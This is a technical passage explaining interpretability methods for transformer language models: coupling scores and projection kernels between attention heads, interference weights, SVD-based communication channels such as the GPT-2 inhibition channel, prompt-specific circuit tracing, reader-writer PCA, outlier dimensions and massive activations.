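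Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the gains and compares only the 64-dimensional subspaces. It finds the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already found, until it has 64 angles. The score is the sum of their squared cosines. Two identical subspaces score 64, subspaces that share 10 dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular score 10, and random subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream average 5.3.

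Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures largely agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop occurs because selecting pairs that score high on at least one measure itself lowers the correlation. Even so, the two measures give very different lists of the strongest pairs, which are the ones researchers mostly look at.

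Yamagiwa and colleagues took the 20 head pairs that scored highest on the projection kernel and the 20 that scored highest on the composition score, and compared each set with the known circuit for completing sentences with a name. The projection kernel pairs linked more of the circuit's heads to one another, while many of the composition score pairs included heads with no assigned role. In a two-layer model, the projection kernel was high between both previous-token heads and the main induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these links and was noisier elsewhere.

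This favours the projection kernel for finding heads with known functions, but the test is limited because a head with no role in one circuit may have an important role in another. The kernel also ignores the gains, so it counts a direction that a head barely uses as fully as its main one. The composition score is closer to measuring how much of one head's output the other reads, while the kernel is closer to measuring how many dimensions the two heads share. Both methods rank L4H11 highly as a writer to induction heads, so that result does not depend on which one is used.

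### Interference weights

The main objection to all these scores is that feature directions in superposition are not all perpendicular, so the product of a write direction and an unrelated read direction will usually not be zero. Suppose three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and each has its own writer and reader. When one feature is active with strength 1, its own reader receives 1 and the other two receive −0.5 each. All nine writer-reader pairs therefore have nonzero products, although only three of the connections are necessary.

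Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unneeded connections interference weights. They trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the strengths of the features, b is a bias and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW contains the virtual weights between features. The network only has to return each feature unchanged, so it needs only the connections from each feature to itself. The researchers also trained a second network from a different random start. The weights from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

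In that network, a threshold on weight size would remove much of the interference, but this may fail in practice. When the researchers had a network with only 16 dimensions imitate a harder circuit, with many connections of different strengths among 128 features, the needed weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. Earlier work had found the same overlap in a real language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text.

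The random-rotation baseline accounts for some interference, because unrelated random directions produce a mean square of 1/d, but it does not account for interference that training produces. In another of the toy models, features came in two sets that were never active together, so interference between the sets did little harm. The weights between the sets were more spread out than those within them, and some were very large and negative. A score calculated from weights alone can therefore be far above chance for two components that never interact. Olah and colleagues presented all this as preliminary work in which readers should have low confidence.

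### Interference in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a transformer trained on real text and code. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. They then multiplied out the connections among tokens, positions, features and output scores, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

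They measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions in either direction. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of output token j, it is approximately

½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is the activity of the source and p_j is the probability the model gives to token j. The formula shows how a large weight can have almost no effect: this happens if the source is rarely active, or if the token is never plausible when it is. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error when one removes the weight. A negative value means that the model would do better without it.

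In one example, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after "IN". The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect is harmful. Other large weights are useful, such as those from a feature that responds to Chinese text, where the largest lead to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

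Turner and colleagues found both helpful and harmful weights at every size. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a total of 3.38. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of weights in order of size raised the error much more. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and in each family of connections the strongest of them was at least ten times as strong as any harmful weight.

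In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, although some of these estimates were too uncertain to be sure of the sign. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that most virtual weights are just noise. Even a strict count leaves tens of millions of helpful weights, more than the original model has parameters. Most of them contribute very little, and about 2.4 per cent of the weights would account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness in the sample.

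Another path can also cancel the effect of large weights. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive input weights come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount. Someone who scored only the direct path would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position.

### What a high coupling establishes

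These results apply to head pairs only indirectly. A one-layer model has no composition between heads, and nobody has measured what share of the coupling between two heads is interference. But a head's score combines the connections among all the features it handles, so it will include both useful connections and interference.

A high C means that the reader would respond more to a typical output of the writer than to a random vector of the same length, as long as that output uses the writer's high-gain directions. If C is also unusually high for its type and distance, training has probably aligned the two components more than most comparable ones. Even then, the two may not be active on the same text, and the connection may not improve the model's predictions.

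The score also has no sign. A neuron that excites a later one with a cosine of 0.5 gets the same C as a neuron that inhibits it with a cosine of −0.5. For heads, one has to examine the product itself to see the difference. Elhage and colleagues did this for the induction heads in their two-layer model by following the K-composition path from tokens to tokens. The resulting matrix had mostly positive eigenvalues, as it should if the heads match a token with earlier copies of itself.

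Scores computed from the weights give mixed results when compared with the running model, even for a single feature. *Circuit Insights* (2025) examined a feature that responds to forms of the word "all". One of its strongest connections by weight, from a first-layer feature, was also among the main contributors when the model processed a sentence containing the word. But the vocabulary tokens with the strongest weights to the same feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to "all".

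Measuring how much every connection in a large model helps would take too much computation, since a dictionary of ten million features has 100 trillion pairs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead trains a ranking of the weights, keeps the highest and sets the others to zero. On the 2025 toy problem, the filtered network had a lower error than the original, which shows that the ranking had removed harmful weights. Another approach decomposes a model's weights into separate mechanisms without first choosing features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this has recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but researchers have yet to test it on a problem where they know which part of the weights is interference.

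## Splitting attention heads into separate channels

In GPT-2 small, an attention head can write along 64 perpendicular directions, but it may use only one or two of them to communicate with a particular later head. The coupling coefficient averages over all 64, so a strong connection that uses so few directions can go undetected. We can find such a connection by splitting the head's matrix into 64 simpler ones and scoring each separately.

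### From one head to 64 pieces

A singular value decomposition writes the OV matrix of a head as

W_OV = s₀u₀v₀ᵀ + s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃u₆₃v₆₃ᵀ

Here v_k are the read directions, u_k are the write directions, and s_k are the gains, ordered from largest to smallest. Each term, or piece, is a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of the stream with v_k, multiplies it by s_k, and writes the result along u_k.

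If C_k is the coupling of piece k alone with some reader, the coupling of the whole head is given by

C² = Σ q_k C_k²

where q_k is the piece's share of the head's total squared gain. The gain of a piece cancels out of its own score C_k, but a piece with a small gain has little weight in the total.

Suppose a writer and a reader each spread their gain evenly over 64 directions, share only one of them, and are otherwise randomly oriented. The piece that writes along the shared direction scores 0.125, and the other 63 score about 0.036, the chance level. The whole head scores 0.039. Its C² is only 16 per cent above chance, which would not stand out, because most trained heads differ from chance anyway.

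To look for a channel between two heads, one can proceed as follows:

1. Multiply W_O by W_V for the earlier head and decompose the product.
2. Score each of the 64 pieces against the later head's QK matrix, its transpose or its OV matrix, depending on the type of composition.
3. Look for pieces that score far above the rest.
4. Score these pieces against other heads, to find what else writes or reads along the same directions.
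5. Set the gain of a piece to zero, rebuild W_O and W_V, and run the edited model. The rebuilt matrices are U√S and √S Vᵀ, where U and V hold the write and read directions and S holds the remaining gains.

The decomposition always returns perpendicular directions, even if the head's features are not perpendicular. If two features lie at 60 degrees to each other, at most one can match a write direction exactly. The pieces therefore may not correspond to anything the model uses, but Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, suggest a reason why they might for the QK matrix. Of all rank-one matrices with a given norm, the one that gives the highest attention score to a pair of vectors x and y is proportional to xyᵀ. Training might therefore build one piece for each important pair, provided the vectors in different pairs are nearly perpendicular.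 *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that this happens in a toy model. Early in training, a feature's contribution to attention was spread over several of the ten pieces, but later only one piece made a significant contribution.

### The inhibition channel in GPT-2 small

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) splits the heads of a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped by intervention. This circuit supplies "Mary" in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, a task known as indirect-object identification (IOI). Head L3H0 detects that "John" occurs twice. Four "inhibition heads" (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) read this signal and write another, which makes the "mover head" L9H9 attend less to "John". The mover head then attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output.

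The researchers examined two links in this circuit and one in the induction circuit:

| Writer and reader | Composition | Pieces of the writer that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| L3H0 to the inhibition heads | V | two |
| Inhibition heads to L9H9 | Q | one in each head |
| L4H11 to the induction head L5H5 | K | none |

Scores for whole heads were of little use because heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. After the split, one piece of L8H6 had a coupling score with L9H9 five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. Merullo and colleagues call this piece 8.6.2, where the final 2 is the piece number.

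A plausible explanation for the failure with K-composition is that an induction head has to match tokens from the whole vocabulary, which takes many dimensions, whereas an inhibition signal only has to pick out one of a few positions. This would also explain why L4H11 is so easy to find with Wang's scores for whole heads, since averaging does little to weaken a connection that uses many dimensions.

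To test the channel, Merullo and colleagues measured L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the other name. Removing the top-scoring piece of a single inhibition head usually lowered this measure by 7 to 14 per cent, though it made little difference for L7H3. The measure fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only the top-scoring piece of each inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they instead kept only the piece with the largest gain. A head's strongest output direction is therefore not necessarily the one that a given later head reads.

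They also replaced the entire output of L8H10 with a multiple of its top piece's write direction, which removed any information the head had taken from the prompt. Negative multiples shifted L9H9's attention away from whichever name came first in the sentence, and positive multiples shifted it away from the second. The channel thus carries a name's position, regardless of which name it is. Other heads and pieces, used as controls, did not have this effect.

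An edit like this can give misleading results if it opens a path that the model does not normally use. To check for this, the researchers swapped the channel's contents between prompts that differed only slightly. This reduced the difference between the two names' scores by 97.5 per cent and switched the answer in 35 per cent of cases. In earlier work, a direction optimised for this purpose had achieved 111.5 and 45.1 per cent respectively.

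Some pieces with high scores have a less clear effect. Merullo and colleagues searched the weights for other pieces that write to L9H9 and found that the strongest was a piece of L8H3, a head with no assigned role in the IOI circuit. This head attends to words that could plausibly come next, such as "book" after "I am reading the". Adding a large multiple of the piece's write direction raised L9H9's average attention to these words only from 9 to 12 per cent, and the effect varied between examples.

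### Three dimensions for the items of a list

Merullo and colleagues then gave the model a shopping list, followed by a second sentence that repeated all but one of the objects in a different order. The model had to name the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the model tended to choose the last object whether or not it was correct.

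With more than two objects, a single piece could move L9H9's attention only to the first or last. The researchers therefore combined the top pieces of L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, which span a three-dimensional subspace, and tried 21 strengths for each piece, or 9,261 combinations. Each position in the list had its own region of this space, where L9H9 attended mostly to the object in that position. The first and last objects had large regions, and each additional object added a wedge between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became thin and began to break up.

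Merullo and colleagues think this crowding explains why GPT-2 small fails on long lists. The crowding and the failures occur together, but nobody has enlarged the space to see whether accuracy improves. Larger models, up to Pythia-6.9B, also get worse as lists grow, though more slowly. The paper does not establish whether they use the same mechanism.

Setting the three pieces to a suitable region raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. The researchers chose the region from the position of the correct answer, so the edit gave the model information it normally has to work out. The gain is good evidence that the subspace controls the answer, but the edit cannot improve a model on lists whose answers are unknown.

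According to the abstract, editing the weights also improves list recall, but the reported list results all come from changing activations. The weight edits concern IOI. For example, Merullo and colleagues found a similar inhibition head with one dominant piece in Pythia-160m, and adding this piece from the finished model to earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition.

These experiments come close to showing that two behaviours use the same channel. The three directions came from the IOI circuit, but they also controlled the answers about lists. On unedited list prompts, the inhibition heads were active and attended to the repeated objects. However, the researchers did not delete the directions on list prompts to see whether accuracy fell, so we do not know how much list recall normally depends on them. The two behaviours also use the same inhibition heads and the same mover head,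 so the model seems to reuse part of a circuit as a unit.

### Signals that depend on the prompt

Merullo and colleagues chose pieces mainly by their weights. Franco and Crovella instead asked which pieces of a head's QK matrix matter on a given prompt. The decomposition splits the attention score of positions i and j into 64 terms:

Σ_k (x_iᵀu_k) σ_k (v_kᵀx_j)

Here u_k and v_k are the query-side and key-side directions, and σ_k is the gain. Some terms are positive and others negative. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and use the few large positive terms that remain to identify the signal.

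On 256 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, this left 20 terms or fewer in most cases, and often just two or three. L4H11 mainly used one piece to find the previous token, L8H6 used about six, and L3H0 used many, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens. Results were similar on ordinary text. When a head was not attending strongly to any one token, it used a completely different set of pieces, so a fixed set chosen from the weights cannot describe everything a head reads.

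Franco and Crovella then traced the signals backwards from three mover heads. For each signal, they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70 per cent of it. In the most frequent part of the resulting graph, 52 per cent of the heads belonged to the published IOI circuit, and the graph contained 69 per cent of that circuit's heads. The graph left out MLPs.

To test a link, Franco and Crovella removed its signal either from the writer's output, which could affect all later components, or only from the input of one reader. Almost all the links they tested mattered for the task, even though removing the signal at one reader typically left the cosine between the old and new stream vectors above 0.999. Sometimes removing the signal at the writer did more damage than removing it at one reader, which they suggest happens when several paths share the signal. In other cases removing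 it at the reader did more damage, presumably because later components changed the signal after it was removed at the writer.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, made the goal more precise. When a head attended to a token, they looked for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. Their method needed only one run of the model on a prompt, but it chose the components and the subspace separately and approximated the softmax by a linear measure.

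Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, removed both shortcuts. They treat every combination of one earlier component and one singular direction as a separate candidate and estimate its effect on the actual attention weight. They then remove the candidates in order of effect until the weight falls below a threshold. The graphs became much smaller:

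| Model, on IOI | Components, 2025 method | Components, 2026 method | Links, 2025 method | Links, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Many components in the older graphs were therefore unnecessary for explaining the attention. On IOI and two other tasks, most of the remaining signals used a single singular direction. This supports the 2024 finding that heads communicate through very few dimensions, and extends it to a model with two billion parameters. A language model wrote short descriptions of the signals. These descriptions passed a statistical test for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, so many signals that affect attention still have no simple description.

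Merullo and colleagues could not calculate Q or K scores for many newer models, because these models rotate queries and keys according to position. The 2026 method from Franco and colleagues solves this by applying the rotation to the stream vectors first, so each head again has a single QK matrix to decompose.

### A bridge between many heads

*Talking Heads* found no dominant piece in the induction link, which may use a broader channel. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) first trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to copy repeated sequences. After about 2,000 training steps, the model suddenly began to copy sequences with unfamiliar lengths and token frequencies. At the same time, the first head's main write directions became aligned with the second head's main read directions.

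They then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 and eight larger models from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon, OLMo and Gemma families. They selected an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model. Their "common bridge representation hypothesis" is that the earlier heads write to one small subspace and the later heads read from it. To estimate this subspace, they stacked the QK matrices of the induction heads, decomposed the stack and kept the strongest read directions. In GPT-2 they kept 50, and in the other models they kept a number equal to a twentieth of the residual stream's width.

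Song and colleagues swapped the QK matrices of induction heads with one another. This changed the models' ability to copy only slightly, but using QK matrices from random other heads reduced it sharply. They also edited a quarter of all the attention heads to restrict what they could read when computing attention scores. Copying accuracy fell a little when these heads could read only the bridge subspace, and collapsed when they could read everything except that subspace.

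The collapse alone is weak evidence of a shared subspace, because deleting the induction heads' strongest read directions should harm copying whether or not the heads share them. But seven heads with unrelated 64-dimensional subspaces would need 448 dimensions, and a 50-dimensional bridge could not hold most of what they read. The mild loss with only the bridge and the success of the exchange therefore suggest that the heads read a common subspace, though they do not show that all the heads use any single direction in it. Song and colleagues report similar results for IOI and two other tasks.

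The projection kernel suits a broad overlap of this kind because it counts all shared dimensions equally, but it would be a poor tool for finding a one-dimensional channel. If two heads share one direction exactly and are otherwise random, the kernel rises only from 5.3 to about 6.2 out of 64. Yet the strongest links that Yamagiwa and colleagues found in GPT-2 small include those from the inhibition head L8H10 to the mover head L9H6 and to two backup mover heads. These heads probably overlap in more dimensions than the one that *Talking Heads* isolated, and heads other than L9H9 also read from L8H10. For V-composition, by contrast, only one of the top 20 links joined two heads with known roles.

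The kernel also gives high scores between L4H7 and many later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues call L4H7 an "Identity Head", which suggests that it passes on its input largely unchanged. If so, it could score highly with many later heads without having a special channel to any of them. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found the kernel useful for comparing heads with known IOI roles in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

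### Reusing a head and reusing a direction

A head with 64 dimensions can use different directions in two tasks, so evidence that tasks share heads does not show that they share directions. Merullo's earlier paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), studied the reuse of heads by comparing IOI with a task about the colours of objects. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), the 2023 paper's interventions gave evidence of common computational steps, and a later study by other researchers found that the model also reused the IOI circuit on reworded prompts, with additional input connections.

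Franco and colleagues separated the two kinds of reuse by tracing IOI prompts in four languages. The model used many of the same components in all four, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. Even within English, GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, and the same head could receive different signals depending on which name came first. The inhibition channel reported in 2024 is therefore probably not the only way the model identifies the right name.

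The reverse also occurs, since several heads read the same subspace in the bridge experiments. But even when two tasks share both heads and directions, this may be because they produce their answers in the same way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* raises this problem for its own comparison of symbolic and natural-language prompts, which both ask for a yes or no answer. A similar doubt applies to the shopping lists and IOI, because both tasks require the model to copy one item from the prompt and avoid the others.

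## Finding directions that the whole model uses

GPT-2 small has 28,512 coupling scores between heads, and each measures only one writer and one reader. To find directions that the whole model uses, Wang scores single directions instead of pairs of heads. A direction's score, called its total strength, is the sum of its shares over all the matrices involved. Wang calls the method reader-writer PCA, after principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most.

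### Pooling the matrices

The share of a weight matrix X along a unit direction v, ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖², is equal to

vᵀGv / tr(G), where G = XXᵀ

G is the Gram matrix of X. In GPT-2 small it has 768 rows and columns however many columns X has, so we can add the Gram matrices of very different components. Its trace tr(G), the sum of the entries on its diagonal, equals ‖X‖². The method has five steps:

1. Take W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O from every head, together with the embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-2 small has 4 × 144 + 3 = 579 of these matrices.
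2. Fold the fixed part of layer normalisation into the matrices that read, and subtract the mean from those that write.
3. Compute the Gram matrix of each one and divide it by its trace.
4. Add the results to get a single 768 × 768 matrix, S.
5. Find the eigenvectors of S and sort them by eigenvalue.

The total strength of v is now vᵀSv. An eigenvector is a direction that S stretches without turning, so that Sv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is its total strength. Because S is symmetric, it has a full set of eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … at right angles to one another. Any unit direction is therefore a sum of terms a_k v_k in which the a_k² add up to 1, and its total strength is

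vᵀSv = Σ a_k² λ_k

A direction's total is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest one. The first eigenvector's total equals that largest eigenvalue, and each later eigenvector has the highest total among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Wang keeps the first ten eigenvectors as the global bands.

Dividing by the trace gives each matrix a total weight of 1, so the eigenvalues of S add up to 579 in GPT-2 small, and a random direction has an average total of 579/768, or about 0.75. The token embedding, despite having roughly 50,000 columns, has the same weight as the key matrix of one head.

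For the invented model with eight components, the method gives

S = 3uuᵀ + 2.5wwᵀ + 0.5(p₁p₁ᵀ + … + p₅p₅ᵀ)

where p₁ to p₅ are the private directions. The eigenvectors are u, w and the private directions, and u again comes ahead of w, which has more users.

Now suppose we add a sixth component that uses w and a private direction. The totals of u and w are then both 3, as is the total of every unit direction in the plane they span. There are three effective users for u, six for w and eight for the direction halfway between them, but the eigenvalues don't distinguish these directions. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained model, but when two eigenvalues are close, a small change in the weights can rotate their eigenvectors a long way, so a single band is less meaningful than the subspace it belongs to.

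The eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, even when the directions that components use are not. If one matrix uses only direction a and another uses only direction b, at 60 degrees to a, the leading eigenvector lies midway between them. It gets three quarters of each matrix's weight, for a total of 1.5, but neither matrix uses exactly that direction.

Pooling the separate matrices makes S a cruder measure than the pair scores. S uses W_K instead of W_QK, so it gives full weight even to key directions that the head's queries never match. Its totals also depend partly on how training happened to divide the gain between W_V and W_O. Doubling one of the 64 rows of a head's W_V and halving the matching column of its W_O would not change the OV matrix, its couplings or anything the head does, but it would shrink the head's contribution to S along that write direction.

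### Selecting two positional bands

Wang wanted to find directions that matter for induction, and total strength is not specific to any behaviour. The second step therefore keeps the two of the ten bands with the highest ratio

PosRatio(v) = C²_pos(v) / C²_tok(v)

The numerator is the share of the positional matrix along v, and the denominator is the share of the token embedding along v.

The numerator is there because an induction circuit depends on information about which tokens are neighbours. The denominator lowers the ratio for bands that carry a lot of information about tokens, since these are probably used in nearly every prediction. Removing such a band would harm the model in general and reveal little about induction.

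Induction also has to compare the tokens themselves, so the rule covers only part of what the circuit needs. A ratio can be high just because its denominator is tiny. For example, a band with a positional share of 0.002 and a token share of 0.00001 would rank above one with shares of 0.1 and 0.001. This does not seem to have happened in Pythia-160m, where the positional shares of the two selected bands were at least 125 times the chance level and no other band's exceeded 28 times that level.

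In the same model, deleting the two bands with the largest eigenvalues damaged copying less than half as much as deleting the two positional bands. The method therefore shows that two important directions were among the ten strongest in the weights, but not that the strongest directions are the most important for induction.

For GPT-2, the positional matrix is the learned positional embedding, which is part of the weights. The Pythia models have no such matrix, so Wang estimated one from activations. Wang ran 32 sequences, each a start token followed by 127 random tokens, and averaged the residual stream at each position as it entered the middle layer. Subtracting the overall average left an estimate of the part that depends on position. Wang repeated this in Pythia-160m with between 4 and 128 sequences and got the same two bands every time. For the Pythia models, then, the method uses weights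 to find the ten bands and activations to choose between them.

The cutoff of ten is also a choice, because the eigenvalues of GPT-2 small decay smoothly, with no gap separating shared directions from the rest. A different cutoff would change which candidates the ratio is applied to.

Finally, S leaves out the MLP neurons, so a direction that thousands of neurons use could have a low total. Adding them would require deciding how much their votes should count, because the neurons of GPT-2 small have 73,728 read and write directions, which would far outnumber the other 579 matrices if each had one vote. The bands are therefore directions that the attention heads use most, and the method does not test whether the neurons use them too.

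### Directions that stand out in activations

Researchers have more often looked for important directions in activations than in weights. Activation PCA collects stream vectors from many tokens at one layer, subtracts their average, and finds the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. The result depends on the layer and the text. Reader-writer PCA also ends by finding eigenvectors, but its matrix S measures how the weights are oriented rather than how much the stream varies.

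Outlier dimensions are single coordinates of the residual stream that have unusually large values on many tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called them rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite*. Wang ranks coordinates by the root mean square of their values, and the top two in GPT-2 small are 447 and 138.

A massive activation is a single number at one coordinate and one token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) loosely defined it as a value whose size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median of its layer. In Llama 2 7B, they found up to four such values among about 40,000 in the stream for a short sentence. All were at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only on the first token.

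Outlier dimensions and massive activations can involve different coordinates, though they are easy to confuse. Sun, Chen and colleagues used an earlier definition of outlier dimensions, which requires large values at many layers and tokens, and found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of these dimensions contained the massive activations.

### What outlier dimensions do

Timkey and van Schijndel found that between one and five coordinates dominated the cosine similarity of token vectors in GPT-2 and three other models. When they removed the three most dominant coordinates from the last layer of GPT-2, the similarities computed without them explained only 23 per cent of the variation in the original similarities. They also set single coordinates to zero and found that those that dominated similarity did not dominate the model's predictions. The values of these coordinates were strongly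 related to a token's position in the text and to punctuation.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) suggests that many of these coordinates act as constants, with nearly the same value for every token, in both GPT-2 and newer models. They still affect every other coordinate, because layer normalisation divides the whole vector by a scale that depends mostly on them, so a small relative error in one of them disturbs the rest of the vector at the next step.

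In the last layer, outlier dimensions have a more specific function, which is to favor frequent tokens. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* examined eight models and found between 4 and 38 outliers in each, counting a coordinate as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 text fragments was in the top 1 per cent. Setting all 36 in Pythia-12B to zero lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent, while removing 36 random coordinates made almost no difference. The edited model also predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504, because it predicted common words like "the" less often. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outliers hardly changed accuracy.

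Most of these last-layer coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers, and their function involves only one component, the unembedding matrix. A coordinate can therefore have large values and a strong effect on the output without being shared by many circuits.

The large values can also come from a few of the components that write to the stream. *VISIT* (2023) found a few very active neurons in a layer of GPT-2 medium whose write directions have three exceptionally large entries. These entries help create the outlier dimensions. The neurons do not seem to represent any particular topic, so *VISIT* suggests that they add something like a constant bias.

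### What massive activations do

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether massive activations carry information. When they set these activations to zero at the layer of Llama 2 7B where they first appear, the model stopped working as a language model, but replacing them with their average values hardly changed its performance. The model therefore needs these activations to be large, but not to vary with the text.

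Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the values arise. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's MLP writes them and an MLP near the end writes roughly their negative. The layers in between change them very little. In the MLP that creates them, the output at an affected coordinate k is approximately

λ_k (s·x)²

where x is the normalised stream vector and s is nearly the same direction for all the affected coordinates. When x points along s, all these coordinates become large together, in proportions set by the constants λ_k. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces massive activations to the normalisation and MLP weights of a single layer, from which the residual connections carry them forward.

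The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way in every prompt, and this moves it towards s. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Normalisation then divides the vector by its very large length, which leaves nearly the same result whichever token came first. Many heads use this nearly constant vector as an attention sink, a default place to attend.

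Very few components therefore write a massive activation, but many attention heads read it, even though it carries almost no information about the text beyond marking certain tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters and found that an extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8, and attention sinks remained about as common. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. Massive activations reappeared inside that channel, which the paper interprets as evidence that they have a function.

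These results are compatible because a trained model may depend on massive activations even if a different design could do the same job without them. The first experiment changed the normalisation that makes large values useful, and the second changed where the model stores its answer.

### Comparing the planes

Wang compared the plane spanned by the two positional bands with three others: the planes spanned by the first two components of activation PCA, by the two largest outlier dimensions, and by the two main directions of the positional matrix.

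Two principal cosines, listed with the larger first, describe how close two planes are, and the projection kernel is the sum of their squares. Both cosines are 1 for identical planes and 0 for perpendicular planes. For two random planes in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the first cosine averages about 0.06.

| Model | Activation PCA | Outlier dimensions | Main positional directions |
|---|---|---|---|
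| GPT-2 small | 0.29, 0.07 | 0.08, 0.00 | 0.41, 0.07 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.25, 0.01 | 0.16, 0.00 | 0.36, 0.23 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.16, 0.10 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.66, 0.12 | 0.59, 0.00 | 0.65, 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.26, 0.02 | 0.21, 0.01 | 0.24, 0.02 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83, 0.26 | 0.84, 0.34 | 0.80, 0.01 |

In GPT-2 small and large, the positional bands are about as far from the outlier dimensions as a random plane would be. In Pythia-6.9B, one direction in the plane is within 33 degrees of the plane of the outlier dimensions. The second cosine is low for every model, so each plane contains at least one direction that none of the other methods found. Wang's claim that the plane is distinct from the others is correct for the plane as a whole, but two of the six models have a large overlap.

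Activation PCA and the outlier dimensions mostly agree. Their first cosine is between 0.93 and 0.998 in five of the six models, because a coordinate with a very large spread dominates the covariance matrix. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found the same effect in other models. One or two principal components explained 50 to 90 per cent of the variance where the middle layers had very large activations, while it took hundreds in models with smaller activations.

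The sample of tokens probably matters as well. *Model Internal Sleuthing* lists Llama-3-8B among the models with small activations, with a maximum of 30 to 40, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that almost any token produces massive activations in that model when it is first in the input. A sample with few first tokens would miss most of these activations.

### Large variance and wide use

A direction can have high variance in the activations even if few components write to it. Suppose a neuron writes 1,000 along a direction e at the first token of every 100-token text, and nothing at the other tokens. The amount along e has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9,900. Twenty heads write independently along another direction f, each with a variance of 1, so the variance along f is 20. Activation PCA ranks e far above f, although the weights show one writer for e and twenty for f. Reader-writer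 PCA leaves out neurons, so it would not count the writer of e.

Heads that read e do contribute to S, but they may not need large weights to respond to e. After normalisation, a typical coordinate in GPT-2 small has a size of about 1, but a single dominant coordinate can reach about 28, the square root of 768. A head with an average weight on that coordinate could still receive a strong signal from it. The model can also learn a small normalisation gain for a coordinate that is always large. Wang folds the gains into the reading matrices, so such a coordinate would get a low total even if every head responded to it.

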